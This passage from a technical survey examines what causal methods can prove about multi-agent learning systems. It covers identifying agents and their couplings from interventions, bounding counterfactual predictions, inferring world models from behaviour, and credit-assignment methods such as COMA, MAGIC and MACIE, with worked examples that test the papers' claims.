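If we can observe the actions directly, a small experiment can distinguish the three models in the two-agent example. We pay agent 1 a subsidy that raises $u_1$ and wait for both agents to settle. The change in $a_2$ divided by the change in $a_1$ is $b$, which is 0.5, 0 or 0.268 in the three models.

With more agents, one needs more subsidies. Dadgostari and Nazemi simulated eight agents with linear best responses and 400 observations for each set of subsidies, and predicted what would happen if an agent were removed. Their predictions had a relative error of 0.82 with four sets of subsidies, 0.22 with eight and 0.04 with 32.

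They also fitted the linear model to agents whose true best responses were curved. As the curvature increased, the average error in predicting the result of removing an agent rose from about 5 to 35 per cent. These averages cover only the 14 of 20 runs in which the equilibrium solver worked at every reported level of curvature, so they may understate the error.

A second ambiguity arises if we see only sensor readings that mix the actions in an unknown way. Suppose both couplings equal $t$ and the two readings are $a_1 - t a_2$ and $a_2 - t a_1$. The readings then equal the noise terms, $U_1$ and $U_2$, so they look the same for every $t$. In general, if the sensors turn the actions $V$ into readings $HV$, the readings depend on the noise through

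$$H(I - B)^{-1}.$$

For any other coupling matrix $B'$, the sensor matrix $H' = H(I-B)^{-1}(I - B')$ gives the same readings. This holds for every noise distribution, so non-Gaussian noise does not help identify $B$. Subsidies do not help either, because they reveal only the product $H(I-B)^{-1}$. Knowing $H$ removes this ambiguity, but not the one in the table of three models.

Dadgostari and Nazemi use targeted interventions to separate the sensors from the couplings. Each intervention sets one agent's action from outside, so that agent stops responding to the others. Targeting all $d$ agents in turn is sufficient, and targeting $d-1$ is sufficient exactly when the remaining agent directly affects every other agent.

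Suppose we never target agent $r$, and $r$ does not directly affect agent $k$. Then we cannot tell from the readings whether the true action of $r$ is $V_r$ or, say, $V_r + 0.1V_k$, because we can adjust the sensors and the other couplings to fit either. If $r$ does affect $k$, the same substitution makes $V_k$ depend directly on itself, which the model rules out. For example, if shop A's price affects shop B's but not the other way round, we can recover the whole model by fixing B's price but not by fixing A's.

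These counts exclude the small shifts of known size that the analyst applies before and during each targeted intervention to find out how the readings respond. Five agents and four targets require at least 25 such shifts.

Knowing which agents can affect which reduces the number of targets needed. If three agents form a ring in which each affects only the next, an analyst who knows this needs one target instead of all three.

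The theorem applies to linear systems without direct self-effects in which best responses converge. The sensors must stay the same under every intervention, the shifts must not affect the readings directly, and anyone who knew how the sensors worked must be able to reconstruct the actions from the readings. The market with five generators fails the convergence condition. Dadgostari and Nazemi tested their methods only on synthetic and calibrated simulations.

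### Finding out who the agents are

All of this assumes that we know which variables are decisions and what the agents want. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how experiments can reveal both. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

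Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and ends up where it intended with probability 0.75, but otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \cdot 0.9 + 0.25 \cdot 0.1 = 0.7,$$

so the mouse goes right. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and let the mouse learn this, it goes left. It also goes left if we instead change the ice so that it usually slips.

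The mouse therefore responds to both the rule that determines its position and the rule that determines whether it gets the cheese. To find out which it values for its own sake, we can make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. It would still respond to the location of the cheese if getting the cheese had no later effects, but not if its choice had no effect. Kenton and colleagues call a link with these properties terminal. A terminal link runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so finding one tells us which variable is a utility and which is a decision.

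The full procedure tests every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. It fixes all variables outside the pair, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. It then finds the terminal links and assigns the decisions and utilities they connect to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Decisions and utilities that are connected in the game belong to one agent, and each agent has at least one of both.
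- Every agent plays a best response in every situation, after every intervention.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policies without a reason.
- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms through terminal links.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and the agents learn about the change.

Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds every decision, but it may also misclassify other variables as decisions.

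Experiments on reinforcement learners have to include training. A frozen policy does not adapt when the effects of its actions change, so it generally does not count as an agent, but the policy together with its training process does. Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism by observing many rounds after learning has converged. Each test could therefore require a new training run, and the mechanism's value is undefined if the policy never converges. The harvesters first exhausted their stock and later recovered it, so an experimenter who stopped training too early would measure a different policy from the one they eventually learned.

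### New rules for agents near equilibrium

Often we cannot experiment, but we have records of play under one set of rules and want to predict play under another. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) studies this problem for one-round games in which each player has private information, such as how much it values an item at auction.

The standard method for predicting how players will behave under new rules infers their private values from their actions and then solves the game with the new rules. It assumes that play is at equilibrium under both the old and new rules, that only one distribution of values fits the actions, and that the new game has a single equilibrium. It also requires the analyst to know the form of the players' rewards. Peysakhovich and colleagues relax these assumptions by allowing each player to be up to $\epsilon$ short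 of its best payoff in both games. They then look for the lowest and highest values of an outcome, such as auction revenue, that are consistent with the data.

A small $\epsilon$ can make a large difference to predicted revenue. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding their true value, but bidding $\Delta$ less costs them only about $\Delta^2/2$. If both bid $\Delta$ less, revenue falls by about $\Delta$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 therefore allows revenue to fall by about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 0.01} \approx 0.14$, compared with an expected revenue of 0.33. Errors in the values inferred from the old auction can lower the prediction by a similar amount. With 1,000 recorded bids, the statistical error was far smaller than this, so collecting more bids would hardly narrow the range of predicted revenue.

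The effect of near-equilibrium play depends on the agents' couplings. In the games with two numbers, an agent that falls short by $\epsilon = 0.02$ is 0.2 away from its best response. Deviations of this size can move $a_1$ from its equilibrium value by at most 0.12 when the couplings are 2 and −2, but by as much as 2 when both couplings are 0.9.

Sometimes the prediction is uncertain even at $\epsilon = 0$. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated three students who all prefer school A to B and B to C, under an assignment rule that favours first choices. Some students list B first because they would rather have a safe place at B than compete for A. Their lists look the same as those of honest students who prefer B, and the two explanations can lead to different predictions for a new assignment rule.

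Computing the exact bounds is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist. Peysakhovich and colleagues instead use a learning procedure that, if it converges, finds a near-equilibrium that is only locally the best or worst. The true range could be wider than the range found this way, so in practice the result is a sensitivity analysis and not a guarantee.

### What one agent's behaviour reveals

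A capable agent may contain information about the causal structure of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, one can reconstruct that structure from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent predicts whether a road will be jammed and scores 1 if it is right. We tell it that we will cause a jam with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the road alone. If the road would jam by itself with probability $p$, the best prediction changes to "jam" when

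$$q + (1-q)\,p = 0.5.$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. We can repeat this while forcing roadworks to be present or absent. If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$ without roadworks and at about 0.167 with them, we can infer, without observing the road, that roadworks raise the probability of a jam from 0.2 to 0.4.

Richens and Everitt generalise this to almost all decision problems that meet their conditions. If we know the optimal policy for every mixture of simple interventions, we can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent is nearly optimal, we may miss weak causal links, and errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies. An agent trained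 only on the Gaussian data in the first table could not adapt to every intervention, because several causal models fit those data.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that generalise across tasks. It also shows that an optimal agent that maximises only immediate rewards need not learn how its actions change the environment's state. For instance, a pricing program that maximises only today's profit may contain no information about how its rival will react tomorrow.

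Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment is harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where we observed the agent.

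In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, which help 40 and 60 per cent of patients respectively. Suppose we then give every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1, a level that 40 per cent of them had before. The table shows two internal models that agree on everything we could have observed.

| Internal model | Success of treatment 0 with the new drug | Success of treatment 1 with the new drug | Choice |
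|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The two models differ only in what the new drug would do for patients whose blood pressure was not already at 1. We have not observed this effect, so we cannot predict the agent's choice.

The theorem of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. The simplest case is when the agent has no further information about the patient. The drug changes nothing for patients who already had the new blood pressure, so we use their observed success rates. For all other patients, we assume that treatment 1 always fails and treatment 0 always succeeds. If treatment 1 still does better overall, the agent will not choose treatment 0. For example, suppose 90 per cent of patients already had the new blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 succeeded in 80 per cent of cases and treatment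 0 in 30 per cent. With the new drug, treatment 1 then succeeds in at least $0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 72$ per cent of all patients and treatment 0 in at most $0.9 \cdot 0.3 + 0.1 = 37$ per cent, so we can rule out treatment 0.

This is a guarantee about behaviour in an untested environment. Bellot and colleagues extend it, with wider bounds, to agents whose beliefs are slightly wrong or that optimise only approximately. In the medical example, treatment 1 could be at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 in the agent's view. If the agent's beliefs may be off by 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance between distributions, this limit rises to about 55 points.

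### When the other agents keep learning

When several agents learn at once, their behaviour can become correlated in ways that no fixed model of their policies contains. Suppose two agents ignore each other but both improve, so that each one's number rises steadily by 3.5 over training, with independent noise of variance one. If we pool all the records, the correlation between the two numbers is about 0.5, as in the three models at the start. Comparing only records from the same training step removes this correlation but requires many parallel runs.

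Kenton and colleagues' experiments require the other agents' policies to stay fixed while one agent adapts. In the game with couplings 2 and −2, a subsidy to agent 1 affects agent 2's policy only by changing agent 1's policy. An experimenter who let both agents adapt would find a terminal link from agent 1's utility to agent 2's decision, and the algorithm would merge the two into one agent.

Peysakhovich and colleagues' method needs a large $\epsilon$ when learners have not settled, as it would for the pricing agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. The resulting bounds may be too wide to be useful.

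Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem applies only to agents whose decisions do not influence their environment, such as one that predicts traffic without affecting it. This excludes most games with repeated interaction, such as a market where a seller's price changes what its rival learns and charges.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows that part of its environment will change but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision the agent might make, no matter how much of its past behaviour they have seen. An agent whose rival is still learning may be in this position. To rule out decisions, the observer needs to know either how the rival will change or how the payoffs work. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an observer who knows the payoffs can predict that a best-responding prisoner will defect, whatever the other prisoner learns to do.

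## What do causal methods for training and explaining agents prove?

Researchers also use causal calculations to improve training and to explain its results. Most of these methods compute a precisely defined effect, such as how much one agent's action changes the team's reward. Among the methods below, only COMA has its own theorem about where training ends, and that theorem would still hold without COMA's causal part.

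### Credit for one agent's action

When agents share a reward, an agent's useless action looks good whenever its teammates do well. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an old remedy called a difference reward. Each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent.

COMA, which *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced, instead compares an agent's action with what the agent would do on average. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives the formula as

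$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $Q$ is the team's expected future reward, which a central critic estimates during training. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It varies agent $i$'s action, keeps the other agents' current actions fixed, and assumes all agents follow their current policies afterwards.

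In the earlier coordination game, matching on A gives a reward of 1 and matching on B gives 2. Both agents again choose A nine times out of ten. If agent 2 has chosen A, agent 1's baseline is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$.

| Agent 2's choice | Agent 1's baseline | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

Agent 2 rarely chooses B, so agent 1's average credit is 0.07 for A and −0.63 for B. Both agents therefore end up always choosing A, as they did under plain gradient learning.

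This outcome is consistent with COMA's convergence theorem, which promises only a locally optimal joint policy. The proof first removes the baseline. Because the baseline $b$ doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action, its expected contribution to the gradient is

$$b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The remainder is the ordinary policy gradient for a single agent that controls all the actions, so known single-agent results give convergence under the same assumptions. The policies must be differentiable, and the central critic is essential. The result is a guarantee about the group after training, but it comes from the shared reward, as it did for the gradient learners in potential games.

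The baseline is meant to speed up learning by making the gradient estimates less noisy, but even this depends on the game. In the example, the variance of a one-sample estimate of the gradient with respect to agent 1's log-odds of choosing A rises from 0.037 without the baseline to 0.081 with it. Agent 1's rare choices of B usually earn nothing, so they have no effect on the estimate without the baseline, but with it they receive a large negative credit.

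### Weighting neighbours by their effect

In mean-field Q-learning, each agent treats its neighbours as one agent that takes their average action. Ma and colleagues use a weighted average instead, and base the weights on an intervention. They calculate how much agent $i$'s policy would change if neighbour $k$'s action replaced the average action $\bar a$:

$$TE_{i,k} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s, \bar a)\ \Big\|\ \pi_i\big(\cdot \mid s, do(\bar a = a_k)\big)\Big).$$

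Each neighbour's weight is proportional to $TE_{i,k} + \varepsilon$, where a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the weights more equal.

For example, suppose an agent can attack or retreat, and one of its two neighbours attacks while the other retreats. The agent attacks with probability 0.5 when it sees the average of their actions, 0.9 when it sees only attacking, and 0.4 when it sees only retreating. The effects are 0.511 for the attacking neighbour and 0.020 for the retreating one. The attacking neighbour gets 96 per cent of the weight if $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 60 per cent if $\varepsilon = 1$.

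This effect poses no identification problem, because anyone who has the policy network can change its input and observe the output. But the effect is on the agent's policy, not its reward, so a poorly trained agent may give most weight to a neighbour that doesn't matter. The formula also uses only the neighbour's action, so two neighbours that took the same action get the same weight, wherever they stand.

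Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the averaging step. If the Q-function is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, treating a neighbour as if it took the average action leaves an error between $-L$ and $L$. They then assume that the errors from different neighbours tend to cancel. They cite earlier work on mean-field learning for convergence, but that work did not use these weights.

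The experimental results are good. In a battle game, agents that had trained in teams of 64 won nearly all their games in teams of 100 against ordinary mean-field learners that had trained at that size. In teams of 400 they won 32 per cent. Agents with random weights did worse than ordinary mean-field learners, so unequal weights alone don't explain the improvement. The trained agents also learned to besiege their opponents, and in a second game predators learned to drive prey to the edge of the map. Ma and colleagues found these tactics by watching the agents, and their analysis doesn't predict either one.

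### Paying agents for their influence

Another approach rewards agents for affecting one another. Jaques and colleagues proposed an early example, the social influence reward, in 2019. Such rewards can encourage coordination, but an agent can also have a large effect on its teammates by getting in their way.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, try to reward only useful influence, including influence that takes several steps to appear. During training, a learned model of the environment predicts what would happen after the action that agent $i$ took and after each of $K$ alternatives, usually 64. At the first step only agent $i$'s action differs, and then all agents follow their current policies. The influence score is the average difference this makes to the teammates over the next $H$ steps:

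$$c_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert z_j(\hat s^{f}_{t+h}) - z_j(\hat s^{k}_{t+h}) \big\rVert.$$

Here $z_j$ lists features of teammate $j$, such as its position and health, $\hat s^f$ is the predicted state after the actual action, $\hat s^k$ is the predicted state after the $k$-th alternative, and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. Yu and colleagues rescale and cap the score, then add $\lambda \kappa c_i$ to the agent's reward. $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The gate $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is higher when the team's situation has just improved by more than the critic predicted.

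The gate is a sigmoid function, so it never closes completely. A transition of average value keeps half of its bonus, and one two standard deviations below average keeps 12 per cent. All agents share the same gate, so an agent that obstructs a teammate can collect a bonus if the rest of the team does well at that moment.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simple moving particles and six StarCraft combat maps, with five runs each. On the StarCraft maps, their agents won 86.0 per cent of games on average. Agents with an earlier causal reward that looks only one step ahead won 78.1 per cent, and MAPPO, the underlying algorithm without any influence reward, won 73.3 per cent. On three of these maps they also varied the method:

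| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 88.8% |
| Three steps ahead, no gate | 84.4% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 82.5% |
| Eight steps ahead, with gate | 74.7% |
| Ten steps ahead, with gate | 68.2% |
| MAPPO, no influence reward | 75.6% |

Looking too far ahead is worse than not using the method at all. Ten steps ahead, the learned model could no longer distinguish actions with large effects from those with small ones, so the agents received bonuses for little more than prediction errors. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the score's error, but that bound depends on the model's prediction errors and does not limit them.

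One of their propositions gives a condition under which adding the bonus doesn't change which joint policy is best. Suppose the best joint policy beats every other by at least $\Delta$, and let $c_{\max}$ be the cap on the score. The bonuses of all $N$ agents together are worth at most $N\lambda c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy remains the best if this is less than $\Delta$. With five agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, each agent's largest possible bonus per step must be below $\Delta/500$.

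However, there is no positive $\Delta$ if the agents can randomise. A policy that departs from the best one with a probability of one in a million earns almost the same reward, and lowering that probability makes the gap as small as one likes. The proposition applies if one compares only a finite set of policies, such as deterministic policies in a small game, and the best policy is unique. Uniqueness often fails when identical agents can swap roles. Yu and colleagues describe the proposition as a bounded-perturbation result, not a general convergence guarantee. It shows that the bonus preserves the best policy under these conditions, but not that the agents learn it.

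### Filtering actions with a learned causal model

The methods described so far calculate effects from a known policy, a critic or a model of the environment. Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference*, instead had each agent learn an explicit causal graph. Each agent first acted at random, then used a standard discovery algorithm to find which actions and observations affect its reward. During training, the agent calculated the expected reward of every available action under an intervention, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a), o]$, and removed those that scored poorly. If any actions scored above the 75th percentile, it kept only those.

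The experiments added this filter to three learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns alone. Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX train the agents as a team. Depending on the task, the agents had to navigate to separate goals, circle a target as a flock, or pass one another in a narrow corridor. Each result is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Filter improved overall reward | Filter made little difference or reduced it |
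|---|---|---|
| Navigation | IQL | VDN, QMIX |
| Flocking | VDN, QMIX | IQL |
| Corridor | VDN, QMIX | IQL |

The unfiltered algorithms already earned close to the best possible reward, so the filter could increase it only slightly. With QMIX, the filter also reduced collisions in the flocking task.

Accurate causal knowledge seems unlikely to explain the gains. Briglia and colleagues scored the quality of their causal models, with higher scores being better. The best settings scored 0.146 for navigation and 0.444 for flocking, but 0.0 for the corridor, where the filter still helped two of the three algorithms. The causal graphs were scored against a graph that was itself learned from more finely divided data, so even a high score would not have shown that a model was right. The experiments also did not test a filter based on simple correlations, which might have worked equally well.

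A filter restricts the agents' behaviour whatever algorithm they use, but a model learned from random behaviour can be wrong about trained partners. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor. If both go, each loses 1. If one goes and the other waits, the first earns 3 and the second earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing. Against a partner that goes half of the time, going earns 1 on average and waiting earns 0.5, so the filter removes waiting. With both agents filtered, both always go, and each loses 1 every time. This is a guarantee about the group, since it holds for every learning algorithm and starting point, but it guarantees the worst outcome for both agents.

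Briglia and colleagues suspect that most of their failures come from agents learning causal models in isolation while the other agents change. They write that formal convergence proofs "would be a cornerstone achievement", and that a first step would be to define which causal relationships a minimal model must include. They point to a single-agent result in which a learner that knows the causal structure shared by several environments can generalise to new ones with any desired accuracy, but there is no such result yet for their own method.

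### Dividing the credit for a team's result

Causal methods can also help explain a group whose training is over. Weinberg, who developed *MACIE*, asks what would happen if some agents followed a baseline policy, such as choosing at random, instead of their own. Let $Y(S)$ be the team's result when only the agents in $S$ follow their own policies. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{A} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\big],$$

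where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all agents. This is the average amount that agent $i$ adds if the agents switch from the baseline to their own policies one at a time, in random order. The values always add up to $Y(\mathcal{A}) - Y(\emptyset)$, the team's total gain over the baseline. That is a theorem about how to divide a number, and it applies to any group, whatever the group does.

To detect emergence, *MACIE* uses a synergy index,

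$$SI = \frac{Y(\mathcal{A}) - \sum_i Y(\{i\})}{\max\big(Y(\mathcal{A}),\ \sum_i Y(\{i\})\big)}.$$

The index is supposed to be positive when the team achieves more than its members would separately. But each $Y(\{i\})$ includes the baseline team's score, so the sum counts that score $N$ times. If the agents' contributions add up, the numerator is $-(N-1)\,Y(\emptyset)$, which is zero only if the baseline team scores zero. Adding ten points to every team's score could therefore change the index.

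The highest reported index, 0.461, comes from a task in which three agents must spread out over three landmarks. Weinberg interprets it as a team performance 46 per cent better than the sum of individual contributions. However, the team scored −73.4. When scores are negative, the formula's denominator is negative, so the index is positive only if the team did worse than the sum. For an index of 0.461, the sum would have to be about −50.3.

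The software may ignore the sign of the denominator, but the index would still not show emergence. The agents' Shapley values were −6.6, −9.4 and −10.5, which implies that three random agents would have scored about −47, better than the actual team. If the three contributions simply added together, the solo scores would sum to −167, and dividing by 167 would give an index of 0.56, which is higher than the reported value.

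In a grid task with two agents, the team scored 7.69. With a random partner, agent 1 scored 2.36 and agent 2 scored 2.82, so the index should be about 0.33. *MACIE* reports −0.099 and attributes this to the agents blocking each other's paths. But the published figures show no interaction. They imply that two random agents would score about −2.5. Measured from that score, the agents' separate gains are 4.87 and 5.33, which add up to the team's gain of 10.20.

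We can correct the index by comparing gains over the baseline:

$$\big[Y(\mathcal{A}) - Y(\emptyset)\big] - \sum_i \big[Y(\{i\}) - Y(\emptyset)\big].$$

This interaction term is zero whenever contributions simply add up. But it still depends on which baseline policy one chooses. In the coordination game, take two trained agents that always choose B and earn 2:

| Baseline policy | Baseline pair earns | One trained agent with a baseline partner earns | Synergy index | Interaction term |
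|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Always B | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The trained agents and their behaviour are the same in every row, so both measures depend on the baseline chosen for comparison as well as on the trained group. A theorem that bounded the interaction term would therefore have to specify the baseline.

*MACIE* also scores each pair of agents by subtracting their individual effects from the reward that would be lost if both were replaced. With the individual effects as first defined, before any Shapley adjustment, this score is the interaction term with the wrong sign. In the first row, replacing either agent alone lowers the reward by 1 and replacing both lowers it by 1.25, so the score is 1.25 − 1 − 1 = −0.75. *MACIE* would classify these agents as interfering with each other, although each needs the other to earn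 the full reward.

The test agents followed simple greedy rules with preset skill levels and had not been trained by reinforcement learning. Weinberg acknowledges that the framework also assumes fixed policies. In a predator–prey task, for example, replacing one predator with a random agent raised the team's score from 0 to 8.33. The score could change again if the other predator retrained.

### Explaining a single episode

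*MACIE* averages over simulated episodes, so its results are average effects of interventions. After an accident, one may instead want a counterfactual about that particular episode, which depends on assumptions about noise.

Suppose one robot gives way to another robot 50 per cent of the time without a signal and 80 per cent of the time with one. In the recorded episode there was no signal, the first robot did not give way, and the two collided. Would a signal have prevented the collision?

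- If a signal can only make the robot more willing to give way, and never less, the probability is 60 per cent. Of the 50 per cent of cases in which it doesn't give way without a signal, a signal changes 30 points' worth.
- If its random draws with and without a signal are independent, which is the convention of Hammond and colleagues, the probability is 80 per cent.
- If the same random draws that make it refuse without a signal make it give way with one, the probability is 100 per cent.

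No experiment can distinguish these three models, but the code of a simulated agent may show which one is correct, because it specifies how the agent turns random numbers into actions. For other agents, an analyst can report the range from 60 to 100 per cent, or choose a noise assumption and state it. In either case, the answer holds only while the robot's policy stays fixed.
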